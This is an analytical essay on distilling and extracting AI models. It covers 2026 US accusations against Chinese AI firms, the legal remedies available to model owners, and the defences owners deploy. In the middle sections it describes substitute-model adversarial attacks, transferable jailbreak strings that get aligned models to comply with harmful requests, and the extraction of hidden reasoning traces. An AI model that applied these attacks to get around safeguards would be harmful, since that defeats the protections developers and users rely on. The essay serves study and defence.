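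Chinese developers may have turned to copying Gemini after Anthropic and OpenAI made their own models harder to copy, according to unnamed people with direct knowledge cited in The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*.

### The US government's account

The White House made its first general accusation in April, when its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote of coordinated campaigns that used tens of thousands of proxy accounts, according to ASIS International. On 8 September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a more detailed accusation, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026).

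The agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the core of the companies' development strategy. For several companies, they list the models copied and the skills sought, such as legal work and customer service. They also say that the copiers check the quality of incoming answers to detect countermeasures, which is a problem for any defence that relies on altering those answers.

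Some of the agencies' details seem inconsistent. They say that DeepSeek trained its R1 and V3 models on material it took between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of sources includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. R1 came out in January 2025, before most of the listed models existed. DeepSeek updated both models later that year, so the agencies may mean newer versions, but they don't say so. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI offers as a free download, so nobody needs a fraudulent account to use it.

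The agencies also say that Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most advanced models. Two days later, Anthropic reported that only one of its distillation cases involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class. Infobae's summary links Fable to Zhipu, which reportedly tried to extract the model's cyber skills and gave up. Anthropic's report doesn't appear to support the agencies' claim about Kimi K3, though the agencies may know of cases that Anthropic left out.

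These problems suggest that someone assembled the lists carelessly. I wouldn't rely much on any single entry, though the campaigns may still have happened.

### Evidence and replies

Anthropic described its February evidence in general terms. It compared internet addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, and in some cases other companies saw the same actors on their platforms. Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched metadata from the Moonshot campaign to the public profiles of senior staff. The timing of MiniMax's campaign fitted the company's public product plans, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. For the larger Alibaba campaign, Anthropic relied on the fact that all the accounts used one fixed prompt, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude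 sem autorização* (2026).

This is the right kind of evidence for tying accounts to a company, but the February post contains no logs or metadata that an outsider could check. OpenAI published less: Johnson notes that it gave no technical evidence for blaming Moonshot and told him it was withholding further information "for security reasons". Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* adds that OpenAI gave no success rate and didn't identify the models involved. In the summer of 2026, independent researchers showed that outsiders could obtain hidden reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which have since blocked those attacks. This research makes the accusations technically plausible but doesn't show who was responsible.

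The accusers also have their own interests. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and it used the February post to argue for American export controls on advanced chips.

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the agencies' accusations on 9 September, saying that they had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a neutral and widely used technique (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026). The second point doesn't address the complaint, because the agencies accept distillation as legitimate and object to the false accounts and the breach of terms. Moonshot had already denied in July that Kimi K3 was the product of distillation, but this doesn't rule out that the company used some of Claude's answers in developing the model. At the time, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot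 had distilled his company's models.

### How much capability the student gets

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, the best-known study on this in 2023, found that little of a language model's ability could be copied from its answers. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned open models with up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70% of these models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better, but the models did poorly on tests of factual knowledge. On questions that people had typed into Google, the 13-billion-parameter model answered 20% correctly before fine-tuning and 15% after, compared with 31% for ChatGPT. The fine-tuned model had learned ChatGPT's confident, orderly style but not its knowledge, and the raters had mistaken the style for knowledge.

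A less often cited result in the same paper shows that, even in 2023, copying one skill worked much better than copying everything. Training the student on ChatGPT's answers to questions like those in the test raised its score from 20% to 27%, which closed more than half of the gap.

*s1: Simple test-time scaling* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows how far this can go with reasoning traces. The researchers collected a Gemini model's traces for just 1,000 problems and fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on them. On the 30 problems of a 2024 American mathematics competition, the Qwen model solved 8 before the training and 15 after it, or 17 when the researchers made it reason for longer. The Gemini model solved 18. Training on all 59,000 examples they had gathered gave a score of 16, but a difference of one or two problems means little on a test this short.

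In its *DeepSeek-R1* paper, DeepSeek trained a Qwen model of the same size on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. The student scored 72.6% on the same competition, against 79.8% for R1. When DeepSeek instead trained the same Qwen model by reinforcement learning without a teacher, it scored only 47.0%. At this size, learning from a stronger model's reasoning worked much better than learning by trial and error. The experiment involved no theft, since DeepSeek was distilling its own model.

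Data on that scale is affordable. If each example averaged 5,000 tokens (an invented figure), 800,000 examples would total 4 billion tokens. They would cost $200,000 at $50 per million output tokens, the price Exame cites for Claude Fable. DeepSeek's publicly quoted training cost was $5.6 million, a figure the agencies call misleading because it omits the cost of distilled data.

The results of 2023 and 2025 conflict less than they seem to. The earlier students started from weaker models and imitated general conversation, while the later ones started from much stronger models and were trained on one kind of problem with the reasoning written out. A thousand examples can't teach a model much new mathematics, so the s1 student probably already knew most of what it needed and learned to apply it at greater length. Demonstrations of good reasoning won't supply a fact the student has never seen,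 such as a date or a drug interaction. Copying is therefore likely to transfer methods more easily than knowledge, and to help most when the student is already good.

The accused companies have good models of their own, and on this evidence even the smaller campaigns could have helped them. The 16,000 suspicious prompts OpenAI flagged would have yielded sixteen times as many traces as s1 needed if they had all produced usable reasoning. OpenAI says the attempts did not necessarily succeed.

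The agencies' claim that distillation is the core of Chinese development is much harder to justify. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens before any fine-tuning, whereas the agencies speak of billions of extracted tokens across all six companies. Extracted answers can't have replaced that first stage of training, though they could have made up a large part of the later stages, where models learn to reason and use tools. Xataka's *Anthropic ha pillado a China copiando Claude* mentions experts who doubt that distillation alone explains how quickly the Chinese models have improved.

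SCSP warns that benchmark scores can't separate a company's own progress from what it gained by distillation. It reports that Kimi K3 scored 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 tests, while Claude Fable 5 scored 163. To measure the gain from distillation, someone would have to train the same model twice, with and without the disputed answers, and only the accused companies have the data to do that.

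## What the owner loses and what the copy enables

If someone copies a developer's model, the developer may lose customers, because the copier can offer a similar service without paying for the research behind it. The copy can also cause security problems for the developer and others, because whoever holds it can search it for weaknesses that the original shares or use it for purposes the developer would have blocked.

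### The commercial loss

In the earlier estimate, 800,000 reasoning traces would cost $200,000, a small fraction of the cost of developing an advanced language model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google worry that imitators could undercut their prices and take their customers, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*.

Copying saves development costs, but it doesn't make a model of a given size cheaper to run. Greg Brockman of OpenAI argued in Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* that open models aren't "magically cheap", because everyone runs on the same hardware. A copier can still charge less by training a smaller model or accepting a lower margin, since it has less research spending to recover. The owner's loss depends on how good the rival's model would have been without the copied answers, and usually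 only the rival could measure that.

### Terms of service

AI companies have generally relied on contract law against distillation, according to *Distilling the arguments down*, a 2026 essay in a newsletter on AI and copyright. OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its models' output to develop competing models and from bypassing its protective measures. A copier who opens an account and trains a rival model on the answers violates both the wording and the purpose of such terms.

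A contract binds only the people who agreed to it. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) describes how developers can buy logs of conversations that legitimate customers had with a model. The customer who sold the logs may have broken the terms, but the buyer never accepted them. Even when the breach is clear, the owner has to prove its losses and then collect the money, which is hard if the copier is in China and has no assets in the United States.

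American courts may also refuse to enforce terms that give a company control over material it doesn't own. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge in California dismissed X's claims against Bright Data for scraping public posts, partly because X was trying to control the copying of posts whose copyright belonged to its users. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and an AI company could argue that its answers come from a paid service and aren't public.

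### Trade secrets

A model's weights and training methods can qualify as trade secrets because their value comes partly from competitors not having them. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, an owner must take reasonable measures to keep the information secret and show that someone obtained it by improper means. The Act doesn't count reverse engineering as improper. Someone who buys a product and works out how it behaves has a good argument that this is reverse engineering, and a copier who uses only the public interface never sees the weights.

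Owners have a better argument when the copier used deception, because the Act lists misrepresentation as an improper means. The closest precedent is probably *Compulife v. Newman*, in which a rival used a bot to collect millions of insurance quotes from a free website. In 2020, a federal appeals court held that taking so many quotes could be improper even though anyone could look up a single one. In 2024, it upheld a judgment for Compulife on this point.

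However, Compulife's quotes came straight out of its secret database, so a large enough collection of quotes reproduced part of that database. A language model's answers don't contain its weights, and a student model trained on those answers ends up with different weights. The owner would have to argue that the model's behaviour is the secret, although it sells that behaviour to customers. The owner would have a stronger case over the model's hidden reasoning, which it tries to keep secret.

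Owners also struggle to prove a link between the outputs someone took and a rival model's abilities, as the Chinese business news site Huxiu points out in *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026), an article on the American response. The article adds that American prosecutors have difficulty reaching people abroad under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking.

### Copyright

Copyright would have an advantage over a contract because it also binds people who never agreed to it. But American copyright law protects only works with a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), so text generated by a language model usually has no copyright. If a user's contribution did create a copyright, it would belong to the user, who in an extraction attack is the copier. An image classifier's answer, such as "car, 0.867", contains even less that copyright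 could protect.

In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* (2025), a federal judge in Delaware ruled against Ross, which had trained a legal search tool on summaries from Thomson Reuters's rival service, Westlaw. He rejected the defence of fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission, largely because Ross was building a competitor. Ross appealed. The case resembles distillation, but human editors wrote Westlaw's summaries, so Thomson Reuters had a copyright to enforce.

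### Bills and sanctions

Because private claims are weak against foreign companies, American politicians have turned to sanctions. In April 2026, the Trump administration promised to act against foreign companies that exploit American models (Associated Press, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese firms 'exploiting' U.S. AI models*, 2026). The same month, Representative Bill Huizenga proposed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. According to The Straits Times, it would direct the government to identify entities in China and Russia that improperly copy American models. The government would then consider adding them to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, or sanctioning them under a 1977 law on economic emergencies.

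Huxiu reported in July that the House of Representatives had passed the bill. It had apparently not become law by mid-November, when Hansen was still calling for its passage in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026). A milder bipartisan bill from October asks the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, for guidance on countering distillation attacks (Johnson, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026).

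According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), the US government had not put any company on the Entity List over distillation by October. Sanctions would avoid the need to collect a court judgment in China, but officials would still need good evidence of who copied what. China has threatened countermeasures if the United States uses the accusations to hold back Chinese AI companies.

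### The charge of hypocrisy

AI developers built their models partly on other people's work, often without asking. Tom's Hardware mentions pirated books and scraped articles. Many authors and publishers therefore have little sympathy for these developers. Distillation is also common within the industry. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* calls it a standard technique and says that Nvidia's recent Nemotron models learned largely from Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In the trial between Elon Musk and OpenAI, OpenAI's lawyer asked Musk whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, and he replied that AI companies generally do such things.

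The developers reply that distillation is acceptable when the model's owner permits it. Anthropic accepts distillation but objects to competitors who use false accounts to take abilities they would otherwise have to develop themselves. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts distillation as authorised when it happens inside a company or under a permissive licence. On this view, Nvidia may learn from an open model whose licence allows it, but no company may do so by breaking a provider's terms.

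This answers the claim that everyone distils, but it works less well against authors, who didn't give permission either. The developers' defence against authors is fair use, which has had some success. In June 2025, a federal judge ruled that Anthropic's training on books it had bought was fair use, but that its library of pirated books was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. A copier could similarly argue that training on a model's answers is fair use, and those answers usually have no copyright.

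The developers can't easily strengthen their position by claiming intellectual property in what their models' answers convey. *Distilling the arguments down* explains that they would have to argue that something protected in a model's weights survives in the text it generates. That would help authors who already argue that their protected work survives in the weights of models trained on it. Authors who say their work was used without permission also have much the same grievance about the training itself, so the developers' best remaining complaint is about the deception and the broken contract.

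### Finding attacks on the copy

A stolen copy weakens security because an attacker can use it to compute adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that a model gets them wrong. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* describes a stop sign with stickers that a self-driving car could mistake for a yield sign.

The two-input classifier from the section on extraction shows how a copy helps an attacker change the original's answer. For the input (0, 1), the original's total, 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5, is −0.5, which gives a probability of 0.378. To raise the total, the attacker increases x₁, whose weight is positive, and decreases x₂, whose weight is negative. Changing each by 0.2 gives the input (0.2, 0.8), a total of 0.1 and a probability of 0.525, so the answer changes. The weights in the thief's copy have the same signs, so the attacker could have found this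 change without sending the victim another query.

Images need much smaller changes because they contain so many numbers. Suppose a simple classifier takes 150,528 colour values between 0 and 1, and its weights have an average size of 0.001. A person would hardly notice if every value shifted by 0.02, but shifting them all in the right direction adds 0.02 × 150,528 × 0.001 = 3.0 to the total, which raises a probability from 0.20 to 0.84.

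For a neural network, the attacker replaces the weights with the gradient, which shows how the loss L changes when each input value changes slightly. A standard attack, the fast gradient sign method, computes

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

where y is the correct class and ε is the size of the change. Estimating gradients through the API takes many queries, as in data-free extraction. With a substitute, the attacker can compute them offline and then try the finished images on the victim. This works if the images transfer, meaning that they also fool the victim.

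Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. They first attacked a digit classifier hosted by MetaMind, using only the labels it returned. They trained a substitute on a small set of digits, used its gradients to make new images on which its answers would change quickly, and had MetaMind's classifier label them. After several rounds, they computed adversarial examples on the substitute, and MetaMind's classifier misclassified 84.24% of them. Using a logistic regression as the substitute and 800 queries per model, they then produced error rates of 96.19% on a model hosted by Amazon and 88.94% on one hosted by Google.

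The substitute for MetaMind's classifier was clearly less accurate than the victim, so an attacker doesn't need an accurate copy. But the success rates come from easy conditions. Handwritten digits are simple, the changes to the images were large enough to see, and any wrong answer counted as a success, which is easier to achieve than one particular wrong class.

Later results on language models are mixed. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used the gradients of open models to find strings of odd-looking text that make a model comply with harmful requests. They relied heavily on Vicuna, the student trained on ChatGPT conversations. The strings worked for almost 90% of test requests on GPT-3.5 and about half on GPT-4, but only about 2% on Claude 2. They suggested that the strings transferred well to OpenAI's models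 because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT. That can't be the whole explanation, since Claude 1 complied about as often as GPT-4.

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, looked for images that make a model answer harmful requests. Images that worked on one model almost never worked on another, even when the researchers computed them on several models at once. They found partial transfer only between very similar models, such as two with the same starting weights and slightly different training data. If this holds more widely, such attacks may not transfer between a victim and a student trained on its text, because the student usually starts from different weights. The MetaMind result is therefore a poor guide to what a copied language model gives an attacker.

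### Inferring the training data

A copy can also reveal something about the data used to train the original. In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to determine whether a particular record, such as a patient's scan, was in the training set. Models tend to assign higher probabilities to the correct labels of examples they were trained on. If a model assigns a probability of 0.99 to the correct diagnosis for one scan but only about 0.80 for similar scans, the first scan was probably in the training set. In a model inversion attack, an attacker uses gradients to construct an input that the model strongly associates with a class, such as a typical face for one person in a face-recognition system.

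Both attacks take many trials, which the attacker can run on a copy without paying or being noticed. In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues copied a simple face-recognition model of 40 people and then reconstructed the faces from the copy. This took far fewer queries than reconstructing every face through the API.

A substitute can reveal information about the victim's training records even though it never sees them. *Students Parrot Their Teachers* (Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) found that distillation gives those records only limited privacy. A training record influences the teacher's answers to related inputs, and the student learns from those answers. The paper's privacy attacks worked best when the teacher's data resembled the student's, so a thief using unrelated photographs would probably learn less about the victim's records.

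### How cyber skills pass to a student

Developers of advanced language models worry more about the copy's abilities. On 20 November 2026, OpenAI published an internal study of whether a student model learns skills useful for cyberattacks from another model's harmless outputs. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* explains that training on ordinary coding and defensive security tasks may give the student skills that also apply to attacks.

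The researchers fine-tuned two versions of the same pretrained model. They trained one on what a customer normally sees, including the final answers, summaries of the reasoning and the teacher's use of tools. They trained the other on the teacher's exact reasoning traces as well. They compared the two on cybersecurity benchmarks after fine-tuning and again after additional reinforcement learning.

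After fine-tuning, the student trained on the exact traces usually did better than the one trained on visible outputs. After reinforcement learning, it did better only with the largest amount of computation tested and did worse with less, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*. This may be because exact traces teach a student to reason at length, which is a disadvantage when it has to stop early. ANI's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* mentions the advantage with more computation but not that the result reversed with less.

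OpenAI concluded that protecting a model's reasoning can limit the transfer of cyber capabilities. That conclusion fits the first result better than the second. The comparison also measures only what exact traces add to visible outputs, not how much of the skill already comes through in the ordinary answers customers receive. All the student models came from one pretrained model. OpenAI also has an interest in showing that hiding its models' reasoning is worthwhile.

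In a more pessimistic independent paper from September, *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) criticise tests that stop after fine-tuning, because a real copier can keep training the student. With data that anyone can easily get from current APIs, they matched the reasoning gains from attacks that extract the full hidden traces. They studied general reasoning rather than cyber skills, but their finding agrees with OpenAI's results at lower budgets. Hiding the traces may therefore do little to stop a company that can afford reinforcement learning.

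### Whether the copy keeps the safeguards

Anthropic says that illicitly distilled models are "unlikely to retain" the safeguards of the original, but its February post gives no test results. The claim is certainly right for some safeguards. Developers run separate programs that check a model's inputs and outputs, and they ban customers who misuse it. These protections stay on the developer's servers, so a student model can't learn them from the original's answers.

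Refusals are different, because they are part of the model's behaviour and a student can imitate them. Gudibande and colleagues found in 2023 that students trained on general ChatGPT conversations also picked up its caution and wrote less toxic text. But a copier who wants only coding skills has no reason to collect refusals and can delete any the API returns.

*What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026) provides some evidence on narrow copying. The teacher, DeepSeek V4 Flash, scored 45 points higher for censorship on politically sensitive questions about China than on matched questions about other subjects. Student models that learned financial reasoning from it became better at finance but no more censored than the American model they started from. The researchers work for a company that sells financial AI, and political censorship may not transfer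 in the same way as refusals to help with weapons. Still, one would expect a restriction to disappear when the training examples never show it.

Copying may weaken safeguards the student already had. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, 2023) trained a small Llama 2 chat model on Alpaca, a harmless collection of answers from an OpenAI model. The Llama model then complied with about 16% of harmful requests, up from under 1%.

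The British and American governments' AI testing institutes jointly examined Moonshot's Kimi K3, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The model helped develop exploits (programs that take advantage of security flaws) and carry out cyberattacks, and its safeguards didn't stop it. A capable model with weak safeguards is therefore in circulation, but the results don't show that copying removed any safeguards. Moonshot denies that K3 came from distillation, and may never have trained it to refuse such requests.

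K3 was also much less capable than the leading American models, which the institutes tested with their system-level safeguards switched off. On a test with 41 flaws in the Chrome browser, K3 scored 32.2%, while the American models averaged 76.2%. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The British institute had earlier estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones. If that is right, an American developer's safeguards may delay attackers' access to a new cyber skill by less than a year, whether its rivals copy the skill or develop it themselves.

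## Defences that limit, monitor or distort answers

To discourage copying, an owner can return less information, look for suspicious customers, make queries more expensive, or distort the answers so that a model trained on them performs poorly. None of these defences plants anything in the copy, so if a thief gets past them, the owner can neither recognise nor disable the stolen model.

### Returning less

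An owner can easily switch to hard labels, but the Knockoff Nets experiments showed that this weakens copying without stopping it. Honest customers also lose information. A doctor who receives only "diseased" can't tell whether the model's probability was 0.51 or 0.99.

The owner of a language model can hide its reasoning trace. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) counts copying from reasoning traces among the most urgent forms of unauthorised distillation. In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) found that removing the trace cut the mathematics score of a student model, which is trained on the original model's outputs, from 67.8% to 31.4% but made no difference to its ability to write code. The reason is probably that a finished program contains most of its own working, while the final answer to a mathematics problem contains none. The other changes to the output that Jiang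 tested did the student little harm.

A provider can't just delete the reasoning, because the model may need it later. OpenAI and Anthropic send it to the customer in encrypted form, and the customer's program returns it with the next message. After outsiders found ways to recover the hidden text, both companies restricted how customers can reuse these encrypted blocks. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the API now returns an error if a customer has changed the messages, tools or instructions that preceded the reasoning. The rule covers every account on the company's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 models, but on several slightly older models it covers only accounts created since 31 August 2026. On some models, only the account that produced the reasoning, or a linked account, can use it.

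The restriction causes some trouble for honest developers. Many programs shorten the early part of a long conversation to save space, and these may need rewriting. Developers can instead let the API drop the affected reasoning, but the model may then use many more tokens.

In November, OpenAI reported a large improvement in an internal test in which automated attackers adapted their attempts to the model's responses. Attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, but only 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning in the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to ANI. OKDIARIO reports that OpenAI used six attacker models. However, OpenAI ran the test itself, and people may find methods that its attackers didn't.

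Even a 0.2% success rate could be enough for a persistent copier. The s1 experiment needed only 1,000 reasoning traces. If every success yielded one complete trace, collecting that many would take about 1,850 attempts at the old rate and 500,000 at 0.2%. Anthropic has accused several companies of sending millions of queries, so the protection also depends on the provider noticing the failed attempts and stopping them.

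### Watching for unusual queries

In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) proposed detecting extraction from the distances between a customer's queries. For each new query, the system records the distance to the nearest of the customer's earlier queries that the model put in the same class. An ordinary customer's photographs are largely unrelated, so these distances roughly follow a bell curve. Many early attacks made new queries by slightly altering old ones, which produced a cluster of unusually small distances.

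Suppose an ordinary customer's distances are 9.1, 10.4, 9.8 and 10.9, while a thief's are 10.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 9.7 (the numbers are invented). PRADA applies a standard statistical test that gives a value close to 1 when the distances fit a bell curve and a lower value when they don't. It raises an alarm if the value drops below a set threshold. In Juuti and colleagues' tests, PRADA detected every extraction attack then known and raised no false alarms.

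Knockoff Nets, which appeared later that year, sends unrelated natural photographs, so its queries don't show this pattern. *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2019) lists this as one weakness of such monitoring, and adds that the owner has to store every customer's past queries and that several accounts working together can evade detection.

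The campaigns reported in 2026 show how well attackers can hide volume by spreading requests across many accounts. Anthropic says Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days, and Tom's Hardware reports that they went through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than six requests per account per day, which is less than many people send by hand. OpenAI reported 16,000 suspicious prompts, or about four per user. The requests Moonshot forwarded would also have been hard to spot by their content, since real customers had written them.

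A provider therefore has to compare accounts with one another. According to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*, Anthropic looks for repeated requests, similar wording, shared payment methods and matching timing. Anthropic sometimes bans the accounts within two hours of a campaign's start. OpenAI says it acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts every week and shares signs of attack with other providers. Neither company can monitor legitimate customers selling their conversation logs, because the buyer never sends a query.

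On 12 October, Anthropic said that distillers were extracting 90% to 99% fewer reasoning tokens than before (The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*). It credited restrictions on reusing reasoning, bans, and a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract reasoning. It said the classifier's false-positive rate was below 0.1%. If that means fewer than one in 1,000 honest requests, a business sending 100,000 honest requests a day could have up to 100 blocked.

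The claimed drop is plausible but hard to check. Anthropic measured it on its own platform, and nobody outside the company has audited the figure. A provider can count only the extraction it detects, so the figure also falls when copiers switch to methods the provider can't detect. The report that Gemini had become a popular target in China suggests that some copiers may have moved to other companies' models. The figure covers only reasoning tokens, so it doesn't show how much copiers still learn from ordinary answers. Anthropic doesn't know how long the protections will hold, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*.

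### Making queries more expensive

A provider can leave its answers unchanged but require more computation from suspicious customers. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022) proposes that a customer's computer solve a puzzle before it receives each prediction. In a typical puzzle, the computer tries numbers until a hash function, which turns any input into an unpredictable string of bits, produces a string that starts with k zeros. This takes 2^k tries on average, while the provider can check the solution with one calculation.

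The provider adjusts k according to how much the customer's queries have revealed about the model. It estimates this with methods from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much an answer reveals about individual training records. Ordinary customers get easy puzzles and wait at most about twice as long for their predictions, while attackers need up to 100 times as much computation.

At a million tries per second, a computer takes about one second to solve a puzzle with k = 20 and 134 seconds with k = 27. At the harder setting, the 60,000 queries of a Knockoff Nets attack would keep one machine busy for 93 days. This would discourage a student with a laptop, but a company with 100 machines would finish in less than a day. A thief could also open many accounts and use each one only while its puzzles are still easy.

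Anthropic uses fees instead of puzzles. Since 24 September, it has charged for some requests that its classifiers block before Claude answers, so repeated extraction attempts cost money even when they fail. Honest customers may also have to pay when the classifiers block their requests by mistake. Anthropic has lost revenue to its defences too, and says it turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic.

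### Distorting the probabilities

An owner can also return false probabilities, which mislead the thief's training while still being useful to customers. Kariyappa and Qureshi write this as a constrained problem. The owner wants to make the copy's accuracy as low as possible while keeping the accuracy of its own answers on ordinary inputs above some threshold T. For a single answer, this means replacing the true probabilities y with y′, where

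‖y′ − y‖ ≤ ε

and the entries of y′ are still valid probabilities that add up to one. The limit ε controls how far the answer may move. An owner who wants every customer to get the same class as before can add the condition that the largest entry of y′ belongs to the same class as the largest entry of y.

Prediction poisoning, which Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz proposed in 2019, chooses the false answer by its effect on training. With the cross-entropy loss, each training step moves the copy's logits in the direction y − q, where q holds the copy's current probabilities. Take the pick-up from the first example and a copy that still gives every class a probability of one third:

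| | car | truck | frog |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | 0.535 | 0.438 | 0.027 |
| Resulting push on the logits | +0.202 | +0.105 | −0.306 |
| Distorted answer | 0.358 | 0.293 | 0.348 |
| Resulting push on the logits | +0.025 | −0.040 | +0.015 |

The distorted answer still has "car" on top, but it teaches the copy that the pick-up looks more like a frog than a truck. The angle between the two pushes is about 101 degrees, so the false answer moves the copy slightly away from where the true one would have taken it. I made it by mixing 67% of the true answer with 33% of a false answer that gives "frog" a probability of one. Prediction poisoning uses the same formula,

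y′ = (1 − α) · y + α · η

where η is the false answer and α its share. For each query, the owner looks for the η that turns the training step furthest from its proper direction. The owner can't see the copy's weights, so it computes the steps on a network of its own. This takes several gradient calculations per query, and Kariyappa and Qureshi say it makes answers slower by several orders of magnitude.

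Orekondy and colleagues reported that their method multiplied the thief's error rate by up to 85 with little effect on customers. Such a ratio can look impressive just because an undefended copy makes very few errors. Kariyappa and Qureshi found that a copy still reached 63.6% accuracy under prediction poisoning on Flowers-17, a set of pictures of 17 kinds of flower, while the victim model's accuracy was about 91%.

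### Lying only to suspicious customers

Kariyappa and Qureshi's defence, adaptive misinformation, distorts answers only when a query looks unlike the victim's training data. They noticed that thieves usually lack such data and send other images, on which the victim tends to be less confident. If the victim's highest probability is above a threshold τ, the customer gets the victim's answer unchanged. Otherwise, the answer comes mostly from a second network, which the owner has trained to give the correct class a low probability. The switch is gradual.

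Some victim models make high-confidence predictions on every input, as the eye-disease model in the Knockoff Nets experiments did. To prevent this, Kariyappa and Qureshi also train the victim to give every class the same probability on a collection of unrelated images. The owner must be able to retrain the model to do this.

On Flowers-17, adaptive misinformation reduced the copy's accuracy to 14.3%, while the victim's accuracy was again about 91%. Random guessing would get about 6%. The method needs less than twice the computation of an undefended model. Kariyappa and Qureshi ran this comparison to promote their own method, but the gap of 49 percentage points is large.

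Customers with unusual but honest queries get less accurate answers. With τ = 0.7, the saloon (0.867) would get a true answer and the pick-up (0.535) mostly a false one, although both photographs might come from the same car dealer. *Black-Box Dissector* (2021), the preprint that introduced the hard-label attack mentioned earlier, reports the loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10. The victim's accuracy was 91.56% without a defence and fell to 91.23%, then 89.10%, then 85.14% as the threshold of adaptive misinformation rose. Prediction poisoning did not reduce accuracy at a weak setting but lowered it to 89.45% at a stronger one.

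The defence also assumes that the thief lacks the kind of data the model was built to handle. A competitor with photographs of the flowers the model classifies would get mostly true answers, and so would a company that forwards its own customers' requests.

### When the thief corrects the answers

A thief who knows about the distortion can try to reverse it. They can apply the same defence to their own models, whose true probabilities they know, and train another network to recover the true answers from the distorted ones. Prediction poisoning is vulnerable to this because, as Kariyappa and Qureshi point out, its false answers remain correlated with the true ones.

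ModelGuard, which Tang, Dai and colleagues presented in 2024, tries to prevent such recovery by limiting the mutual information between the true and returned probabilities, which measures how much someone can learn about the true ones from the returned ones. One way to do this is to return the same answer for many slightly different true ones. If the saloon and another car have true probabilities of 0.867 and 0.842 but both come back as 0.8, training on those answers cannot recover the difference. Tang and colleagues report that ModelGuard protects better than earlier defences against thieves who try to undo the distortion, and does less harm to the answers customers receive.

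The thief can still use a hard-label attack. In the pick-up example, keeping only the top class of the distorted answer gives "car", the same hard label that an undefended API would have returned. *Isolation and Induction* (2023) notes that prediction poisoning can offer more protection, but only by making the victim less accurate for honest users. The paper proposes training the victim itself to resist extraction instead, which avoids the extra calculations for each query.

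A distortion that keeps the top class correct can't protect a model better than hard labels, which give only the top class, because an attacker can ignore the rest of the answer. Substitutes trained on hard labels can be good enough to sell. To make copies worse, the owner has to give wrong classes to some customers, some of whom may be honest. An owner who accepts that some copying will succeed needs a mark that survives in a copy trained on correct top classes.

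## Watermarks trained into the victim, and whether the copy inherits them

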